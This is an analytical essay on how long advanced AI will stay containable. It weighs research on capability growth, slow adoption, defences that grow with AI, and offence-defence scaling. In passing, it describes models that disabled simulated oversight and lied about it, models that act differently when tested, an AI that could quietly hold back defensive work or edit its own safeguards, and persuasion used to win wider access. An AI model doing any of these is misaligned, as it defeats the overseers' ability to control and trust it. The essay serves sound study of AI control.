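# Arguments that the containable period for advanced AI will be long or self-extending

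## What it means for advanced AI to be containable

An AI system is contained when it can reach only the computers, accounts and people that its operators have opened to it, and the operators can watch what it does, correct it and switch it off. The *containable period* is the time during which AI systems are capable enough to be concerning but their operators can still contain them. Weaker systems could not do great harm even if uncontained, and strong enough ones would defeat the safeguards. People who study advanced AI disagree about how long the period will last. Some expect *rapid closure*, meaning that it ends within months or a few years. Others expect it to last decades, or think that progress in AI will itself keep extending it.

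The containable period begins when AI systems become capable enough to do serious harm if they act against their operators. It ends when they reach the *containment limit*, the level of capability at which existing safeguards would no longer contain them. Better monitoring, narrower permissions and more secure software raise this limit, while a company that drops a safeguard to save time lowers it. The period can therefore end early through carelessness, or last through years of rapid progress if safeguards improve quickly enough.

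### Containment, alignment and loss of control

Containing a system differs from *aligning* it, which means getting it to aim at what its developers and users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways alignment can go wrong. First, developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that their answers were correct, but the answers were not correct more often. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

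Safeguards that contain an AI system should, at least in principle, hold whatever the system aims at, so developers do not have to correct its aims first. Similarly, a bank that requires a second signature on large transfers limits what a dishonest clerk can steal without knowing which clerk is dishonest. A well-aligned system would hardly need such safeguards, but developers cannot yet tell with confidence whether they have one, partly because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues judge that alignment remains an open scientific problem. The length of the containable period matters because people can find and correct a failed attempt at alignment during it, whereas afterwards the failure may be permanent.

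Containment should prevent *loss of control*. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios where one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They focus on active loss of control, in which the systems themselves undermine human control. People could also lose control passively, by relying on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer direct what happens. This could happen even if every system stays within its bounds, so a long containable period would not prevent it.

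On this account, active loss of control requires three things together. AI systems must have the necessary capabilities, including acting alone over long stretches, hiding their actions from monitors and surviving shutdown attempts. They must be prone to use those capabilities against human control, either because someone directs them to or because they are misaligned. And people must have deployed them where the systems have, or can gain, enough access to do damage. A system with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. The containment limit therefore varies by deployment, and a dangerous system behind weak safeguards in one place could end the containable period for everyone.

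In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. They could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new machines, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but they usually failed in basic ways or testers caught them. Some experts thought loss of control could plausibly result in human extinction, while others expected that AI would never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

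By that judgement, the systems of 2025 were below the containment limit. They may already have become concerning, since an AI system can do serious harm far short of permanent loss of control. The judgement is also old for this field, because its evidence stops before December 2025. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, has since investigated how agents behaved in a July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio and colleagues gave no figure for how far below the limit any system was. They wrote that thresholds are difficult to assess, and that capabilities may combine in ways that make it hard to tell when a system has crossed one.

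### A gap and two rates

Suppose all the same that capability and the containment limit lie on a single scale. Call the distance between them G, the rate at which capability grows g, and the rate at which the limit rises d. Capability then gains on the limit at the rate g − d, and the time left is:

T = G / (g − d)

If d is at least as large as g, capability never catches up and the containable period never ends. The same arithmetic applies to a river rising behind a levee while a crew adds sandbags on top. The crew's safety depends on how far the water is below the top and on the difference between the speeds at which the water and the levee rise, so they learn little from the speed of the water alone.

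This is an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody has measured G or d, and the formula treats as constant two rates that certainly vary. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar comparison using a "capability–control gap", defined as capability minus society's capacity to control it. This has the opposite sign from G, so a larger gap is worse. They warn that neither quantity has an agreed scale, and that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin while an unchanging one may already be unsafe. The formula can still help sort arguments. Anyone who expects the period to last must think that G is large, that g is small, or that d is close to or above g, and each claim calls for different evidence.

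### Time horizons

Only g, of the three quantities, has anything like a measurement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, METR, March 2025) introduced the 50% *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

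A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though many readers think it means that an agent can run by itself for that long. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are based on a newcomer to the project, who needs longer than someone who knows the code.

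Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on November 20 that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. That is faster than the seven-month average since 2019 that Bengio and colleagues cited, and faster than the roughly 131 days (4.3 months) that METR (2026) reported in January for models released since 2023. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new set because measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, as it had warned since May.

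Now the formula can take numbers. Let the gap G be six doublings of the time horizon, a convenient figure with no evidence behind it. Six doublings multiply the horizon by 64, which from 27 hours would come to about 1,700 hours, most of a working year. With one doubling every 3.6 months:

- If safeguards stand still, the period lasts 6 × 3.6 months, or about 22 months.
- If the limit rises half as fast as capability, the gap closes at half the speed and the period lasts about 43 months.
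- If the limit rises nine-tenths as fast, the gap closes at a tenth of the speed and the period lasts 18 years.

The last figure, 18 years, is very sensitive to error because it depends on the difference between two nearly equal rates. If the limit rises eight-tenths as fast, the period falls to nine years. Predicting a very long period on these grounds therefore requires knowing d fairly precisely, and there is no established way to measure it.

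The 3.6-month doubling time is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, and a 10 percent change would shift the 22-month figure by about two months. The time horizons are less certain, because counting failed human attempts raises them by 28 to 47 percent, or roughly half a doubling.

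The unit used to measure AI time horizons is a bigger problem than the rate at which they grow. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each multiple of human time adds the same difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius are equal. Six doublings may therefore be a larger or smaller gain in capability than they appear, depending on where they start, and "half as fast" is less meaningful when the steps differ in size.

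Benchmark tasks may also differ from real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real research inside AI companies are far shorter than METR's trend implies and grow more slowly. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support at least the claim that they are shorter. By October, its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. These results suggest a horizon far below 27 hours, although both shares had at least doubled since March. METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that agents do worse when graders judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

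This objection is probably weaker for containment than for the economy. Getting past a technical barrier has a clear test of success, much like the tasks METR uses. Operating undetected for months afterwards is messier, and the shorter horizons may better predict how well an AI would do it.

### Long and self-extending periods

A containable period can be *long* because the gap is large or because it closes slowly. It is *self-extending* when progress in AI itself raises the containment limit fast enough to postpone closure, so that d grows with AI capability. The two may look identical while progress is steady, but they differ when it speeds up. The table shows two cases in which the gap is still six doublings and g suddenly doubles. In the first, d stays the same, as it would if safeguards depended on human engineers, budgets and laws. In the second, d also doubles, as it would if safeguards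 depended on AI.

| Speed of the limit relative to capability, before the change | Period with no change | Period if only g doubles | Period if g and d both double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit stands still | 22 months | 11 months | 11 months |
| Half as fast | 43 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| Nine-tenths as fast | 18 years | 20 months | 9 years |
| Equally fast | Never closes | 22 months | Never closes |

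If AI progress accelerates but progress on safeguards does not, a containable period of 18 years shrinks to 20 months, and one that would never have ended lasts less than two years. The period shortens much less if safeguards accelerate too, but unless they accelerate as much as AI does, even a self-extending period eventually ends.

Four arguments for a lasting containable period concern different parts of the formula. If diffusion (the spread of a technology into regular use) is slow, the g that matters is small, because a capability becomes dangerous only as institutions give AI systems the access to use it. If defences and monitoring improve as AI does, d rises along with g. If operators can use trusted AI (systems they have good enough grounds to rely on) to find and fix weaknesses in software and networks, d rises further. If AI systems have no drive to escape, G is larger than it seems,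 because safeguards hold for longer against a system that isn't trying to get past them. Only the arguments about defences and trusted AI would make the period self-extending; the other two would make it long.

Those who expect rapid closure answer that g also grows with capability, because AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, a feedback loop that could end in an intelligence explosion. There is some evidence that this loop has begun. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concluded that its pace of development on well-specified tests was very roughly twice that of earlier years, mostly thanks to AI models. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*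 (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible readings. If AI progress does raise both g and d, how long the containable period lasts depends on which it raises more. A limit that had kept exact pace with capability would start to fall behind as soon as AI research gained more from AI than security did.

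## The case from slow adoption

Even if AI speeds up AI research, a much more capable system changes little until people put it to use, which may take decades. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their influential essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) on this point. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to have large effects but to spread as those technologies did, through firms and institutions that adapt slowly, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They give no date at which control might fail, because they think nobody can usefully plan for the world beyond the one they describe.

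### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new idea to its social effects into four stages. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider spread of its use, which may require new working practices, norms and laws. A company can now put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they distinguish this deployment from diffusion, which depends on how many people actually use the capability, for how long and for what.

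Their main historical example is factory electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them. They had to learn how to do this by experiment, industry by industry.

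AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Errors like this are hard to catch in complex models, which helps explain why institutions avoid such models. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

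The same caution also slowed the development of self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving software improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed tests in more realistic conditions, and those tests produced better data for improving the software. This process took more than two decades because developers could expand testing only as far as safety allowed.

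These examples are good evidence that the benefits of AI will arrive slowly, but weaker evidence that its dangers will. The 40-year delay was in productivity gains, whereas a badly wired factory could burn down in its first week. The cars are a closer parallel, since their danger determined how quickly they were adopted, but it did so because crashes happen in public and regulators can take away a licence.

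### Power and ordinary controls

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that loss of control requires *power*, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that a capable system has only as much power as people allow it. They would rather keep such a system from gaining power. Those who worry about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) generally doubt that anyone can do this with a very capable system, so they concentrate on aligning it.

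Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual way organisations adopt technology already offers some protection, because a system has to prove itself on small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. Suppose a robot is told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run anything important. This process works well against systems that misbehave openly, but a system that behaved well only while people were watching would pass. Bengio and colleagues found that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

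For systems already at work, they reject two extremes. Relying on alignment leaves safety decisions to the AI system. Having a person approve every action loses most of the benefit of automation, so the person becomes a rubber stamp or the firm loses out to a less careful rival. Between the two are controls that engineers have used for decades. An invented example is an AI agent that pays a company's suppliers:

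- *Auditing:* staff check a sample of the agent's payments before it takes over the job, and again every few months.
- *Fail-safes:* if the agent malfunctions, payments stop until someone restarts them.
- *Circuit breakers:* payments halt automatically when the hourly total passes a set amount. Stock markets adopted similar curbs after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.
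- *Least privilege:* the agent can pay approved suppliers, but it cannot approve new ones or open personnel files.
- *Reversible actions:* each payment waits a day before it leaves the account, and staff can cancel it.

These controls work whatever the agent's goals, but only if the agent cannot change them. An agent with permission to edit the payment software could remove the hourly limit, so these controls protect a company much less against an agent that writes the company's own software.

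Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to want such controls, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. Among self-driving companies, Waymo has been cautious and has done best. Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its licence, and Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Where markets fail to encourage safety, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation. Meatpackers, mines, steamboat operators and airlines once competed by cutting corners on safety, and stopped when regulation made them bear the cost.

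They also describe a counterexample, in which social media companies neglected the harms of their recommendation algorithms and neither markets nor regulators did much about it. One reason is that researchers still dispute what social media feeds have done, whereas a car crash is easy to trace to the car. Harm from an AI system that concealed its actions would also be hard to trace, so market pressure is probably weakest in the cases that matter most for containment.

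### Two predictions about human ability

Controls are easier to maintain if AI systems never become far more capable than the people running them. Narayanan and Kapoor believe they will not, because people use AI too, so AI alone should be compared with people using AI. They made two testable predictions: that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

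By late 2026, AI had caught up with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on prediction-market questions. In *Not So Fast*, the forecasting company Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving.

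That objection does not apply to the Metaculus Cup, a live forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. An AI system won it for the first time on September 5, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning system's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only four months. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens.

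AI has matched the best forecasters but not outperformed them, so the first prediction still holds, though narrowly. It has also become harder to test, because human forecasters now use AI in their research, and Narayanan and Kapoor count such tools as part of human ability.

The evidence on persuasion looks worse for them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI models still shifted people's views by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale of agreement. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

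However, changing one's mind about policy is not the same as acting against one's own interests, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily. Attitudes may also be a poor guide to behaviour. Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI could get people to sign real petitions and donate money, but found no correlation between its effects on attitudes and its effects on actions.

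An experiment with investment choices comes closer to the prediction. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had participants choose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund would leave them with less money whatever the market did, because of its fees. A chatbot told to promote the worse fund cut the share of people choosing the better one by 29.3 percentage points, compared with no advice. When presented as a bank's chatbot, it cut the share by 13.6 points more than human amateurs working on commission did, although participants knew that the bank stood to gain. People who said they worked as financial advisers were more persuasive than the amateurs but less persuasive than the chatbot.

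The investors did not know which fund was worse, so the chatbot misled them about their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor may have had a different case in mind, in which an AI persuades people to harm themselves knowingly. But misleading people may be enough to undermine containment, because an AI system that sought wider access would only need its supervisor to believe that the request was harmless.

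When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Without those limits, the models averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Operators could similarly limit how much an AI system writes to its supervisors, though this would make it somewhat less useful.

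### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project is the research group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its members reply that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users of AI, while the boldest users determine how fast it is adopted. Just before they wrote, the social network X had updated its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

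They also argue that individuals bypass institutions. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay for the software and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can open ChatGPT. They cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites a much lower figure from an American Medical Association survey, in which about 12 percent of doctors used chatbots for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The surveys probably counted different things.

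For containment, the number of doctors who use AI matters less than what the AI can access. A chatbot that answers a doctor's question gains no access to the hospital's systems, but an employee who lets an agent work through their accounts gives it all the access they have, perhaps without telling anyone.

The AI Futures Project thinks three groups of users matter most: AI labs, governments and militaries. Labs face little regulation, understand the technology well and already use their latest models in their own work. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of development had very roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, supports this part of the reply. Government staff use AI often, and AI could influence the rules that are supposed to slow its adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately left out militaries because military AI involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis.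 That is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it is a major omission from any estimate of the containable period, because armed forces that fear falling behind a rival have unusually strong reasons to accept risks.

The group also draws a different lesson from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the group argues that self-driving cars took two decades because the software needed so much data, and that future AI may need far less. This is a fair point about learning, but it does not show that regulators would accept a new system after less testing.

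The two camps differ most over whether control can work without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that it can, and that this does not seem particularly hard. The AI Futures Project agrees that controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give people time to find something better. It doubts that they would hold against much more capable systems, and cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will stop ordinary criminals but not the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Intelligence agencies therefore secure their computers and also check that their own staff are not working for the enemy. Aligning AI would be roughly like checking the staff. The group adds that using AI for defence does not help if the defending AI is also misaligned.

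In effect, the AI Futures Project accepts that there is a containable period and expects capability to outgrow it. Whether it is right depends on how far AI can surpass people who use AI. The group sees no reason why the limit should be near the level of today's best humans. It says that someone in 1980 might have put the limit of forecasting at the level of professional pundits, but superforecasters later beat them, and teams with better tools then did better still. In the 2026 results, AI reached the level of top forecasters and surpassed elite debaters, but it is not as far ahead of humans in either field as it is in chess. Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that most limits on an AI system's power are external to it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

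### Whether a hostile AI system has to wait

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor separate two arguments that readers often conflate. Their economic argument is based on barriers to diffusion, and their safety argument is based on control without alignment. They say a reader can consistently accept one without the other. So even if the history of factory electrification is sound, it does little to show that AI will remain under control.

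*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), by the journalist Derek Thompson, accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the labour market but not their view of the risks. In their reply that year, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability (the offence-defence balance) and on how well society can absorb attacks, rather than on slow adoption.

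The concession seems to apply at least partly to an AI system acting against its operators. Such a system would need only one organisation to give it enough access. It could then attack the computers of hospitals, banks and other organisations from outside, as a human hacker would, even if they used no AI.

Unlike a human attacker, an AI system starts inside its operators' controls. It would have to get past those controls unnoticed and then find other computers to run on, and its operators could stop it at either step. Containment at that stage depends on the quality of the controls and has little to do with how quickly the rest of the economy adopts AI.

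The argument from slow adoption is most likely to fail at AI labs, which have the most capable systems, use them first, and use them for work that requires broad access, such as writing software and running experiments. Slow adoption describes the typical organisation, but the length of the containable period may depend on the least careful one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten organisations give powerful AI systems broad access, and that each has a 5 percent chance per year of losing control of one. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Adding a thousand cautious organisations that give AI no such access would not reduce that chance.

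Slow adoption still helps in some ways. If few banks and power companies have handed their operations to AI, a hostile system would have to break into them rather than misuse access it already has, and a break-in can fail or attract attention. People would also keep more of the skills they need to manage without AI, so passive loss of control should be slower. The argument is therefore stronger as a reason to expect limited damage from an early failure than as a reason to expect a long wait before the first one.

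The two camps have since agreed on much of this. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* say that alignment is unsolved, and that people should therefore treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe. They oppose giving current systems autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. Both camps also think rapid gains in AI capability would be dangerous if they happened in secret.

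The camps also agree that AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", which they define as systems that can do virtually everything top humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed if companies develop and deploy such systems within a decade. They do not expect this, because they think such systems could emerge only through long experience in the real world. The camps still disagree about whether controls would hold for systems well beyond human ability. Their shared rule about limiting power also works only if someone follows it, and they note in the statement that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to automate their own research as fast as possible.

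### Resilience as a policy

If attackers don't have to wait for adoption, something else has to limit the harm they do. Narayanan and Kapoor propose *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. The main alternative is *nonproliferation*, which aims to restrict powerful AI to a few actors through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download).

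Kapoor and Narayanan point to the early internet, where malicious programs called worms did billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites. Software makers responded by paying people to report flaws, building safer browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing fixes, and governments did not restrict computers. For AI, they propose that experts use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and that suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders more carefully. These measures would help against both hostile AI systems and human attackers, and would raise the containment limit without anyone having to predict where an attack will come from.

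They object to nonproliferation partly on principle. They call it an extraordinary intervention because it restricts activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens companies for what others might do with their products, and often bypasses normal lawmaking. They also think it would not work for long. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, and open-weight models are at most months behind the best closed ones.

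Resilience may partly conflict with containment. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing models openly so that no single company or flaw becomes critical, but they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The AI Futures Project doubts that wider availability would even help governments respond to emergencies. It notes that sanctions on a terrorist group are easier to tighten with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

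The practical difficulty with resilience is that it takes time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan say that governments have underinvested in it because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US federal government is bad at. Restricting a few AI companies takes only executive action and puts the burden on the firms that create the risk. If dangerous capabilities become widely available within months, defenders have only those months to prepare. The schools, hospitals and power companies that most need protection are also, by Kapoor and Narayanan's own account, slow to adopt anything new, and that would include new defences.

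## The case from defences that grow with AI

Hospitals and power companies may be slow to build new defences, but by the time very capable AI threatens them, they could have similar AI to help build those defences. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, made this argument in July 2025 in an essay about *AI 2027*. In the scenario's worse ending, the leading AI systems gain enormous powers within a few years and kill almost everyone in 2030, using engineered diseases and then drones. Buterin expects slower progress, but for the sake of argument he accepts the scenario's pace and its hostile AI. He objects that the scenario lets only the attacking side use the new technology. It has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet a year later humanity faces the attack with roughly the defences of 2025.

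Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, reposted the essay on LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) and replied to it in a series of comments. Other researchers then joined the discussion.

### Biology, computers and persuasion

Buterin's fullest example is biology. He guesses that filtered air and ultraviolet lamps could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, tests that warn people within hours of infection by a factor of three, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut spread by a factor of 18, if each measure works as well alongside the others as it would alone. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so with these measures each case would lead to at most one more, and outbreaks would die out.

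He admits that installing all this in a few years looks unrealistic today. But he reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put lamps and filters in buildings by then. The defences don't have to be perfect, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. They do need local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control, computer systems it can't hack all at once, and a public it hasn't talked out of defending itself.

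Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts. He argues that an AI that was very good at finding bugs would do great damage if only attackers had it, but that if everyone had it, software companies would run it on their own code before release and leave attackers little to find. His evidence that software is becoming harder to attack is thin. It is a chart of falling bug rates that he had an AI research tool compile. He also argues that if a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI cannot write code free of such bugs, then superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario assumes.

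Buterin expects some bugs to remain because people's intentions are hard to specify, but he thinks this doesn't apply to the code that keeps people alive. That seems hasty, because a hospital's software has to control who may open which records in an emergency, and those rules are both complicated and critical to security.

To counter persuasion, he wants people to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation. It could be slightly less capable than the persuader, provided that spotting manipulation is easier than carrying it out. If time were short, he would settle for giving one to politicians, civil servants and key company staff. But a defence can be feasible and still not exist when people need it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, asked in the comments why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions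 that chatbots had fed.

### Timing, and who holds the best systems

Kokotajlo concedes that real events would probably be messier than the scenario's quick, clean attack, that longer timelines would leave more room for defences, and that a friendly AI of similar strength could foil any particular plan, but doubts that such an AI would exist. This is not explicit in the scenario, but Kokotajlo pictures the leading American company absorbing or crushing its rivals, while its Chinese competitor has raced just as hard and also has misaligned AI.

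Even a trustworthy rival might be too far behind. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead is probably too big to overcome, and would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the front. Aligning a system properly may delay a company by more than three months, so the trustworthy AI would tend to lag. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month lead makes the leader's time horizon 1.8 times as long as the follower's, and a six-month lead makes it 3.2 times as long. If progress became twice as fast, a six-month lead would make it ten times as long.

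Buterin acknowledged this problem in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that steady exponential growth keeps the ratio between leader and follower constant, while faster-than-exponential growth widens it. Whoever made a sudden leap might then take over everything. His case for defence is therefore weakest in an intelligence explosion.

Another researcher, Tom Davidson, replied to Kokotajlo that a six-month lead should matter little if a takeover, like equipping buildings against disease, needs years of physical construction. His argument is reasonable for wars and factories but weaker for hacking, where an attacker six months ahead could finish before defenders had a comparable tool.

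The commenter abramdemski raised a deeper difficulty. The defences in Buterin's world would come from AI, and if all the best AI systems were on the same side, they could fail to produce the defence that would stop them, or produce a poor version. Davidson thought people could catch this by asking the AI for its 50 most promising defensive projects, asking human experts for 50 of their own, and treating a good idea that only the experts had as a warning sign. They could then train the AI to stop holding back.

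Kokotajlo expected the warning to go unheeded. He argued that outside experts could easily list steps OpenAI should take to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and that OpenAI would probably be taking none of their top ten. Few people treat that as proof of bad intent, because people can always disagree about priorities. A hostile AI could similarly put effort into conspicuous defensive projects and neglect the ones that mattered. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, replied that a company's whole staff has far more influence over its AI than a few critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that things would be different if everyone at the company distrusted the AI, but he had imagined a company where the leaders trusted it and a few junior employees were worried.

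Much of this dispute concerns a time when AI can no longer be contained and its operators already trust it. Before then, people can still check much of what AI builds for them, so defences they install early are worth more than defences they plan to have a superintelligence build later.

Kokotajlo also questions how far defences can replace control over the most powerful AI. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves. But societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since nobody can go through life in body armour. Secure computers can stop a hostile AI from gaining military power, but if it already commanded the armies of the United States and China, an unhackable power grid would not help France much.

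### When more effort favours the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe had worked out a more careful version of Buterin's claim about software six years earlier, in a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute called *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). They concluded that in many kinds of conflict, when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

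Their simplest illustration is a border wall. Half a wall is nearly useless, because invaders go round it, so the second half is worth far more than the first. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany took advantage of the gap. More investment helps the attacker exploit gaps until the defender can cover everything.

For software, the border is the set of flaws that nobody has yet found. Attackers want *zero days*, which are flaws that they know about and the software's makers do not. Suppose a system has 300 flaws, attackers find a share a of them, and defenders find and fix a share d. (Here d is a share of flaws, not the speed at which the containment limit rises.) If the two sides search independently, the number that attackers can use is:

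300 × a × (1 − d)

If better AI improves both sides' searches equally, a and d rise together. The table shows the result, along with two cases in which defenders fix only part of what they find.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable if defenders fix all they find | Usable if they fix nine-tenths | Usable if they fix a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 27 | 30 |
| 50% | 75 | 83 | 143 |
| 90% | 27 | 51 | 246 |
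| 99% | 3 | 32 | 268 |

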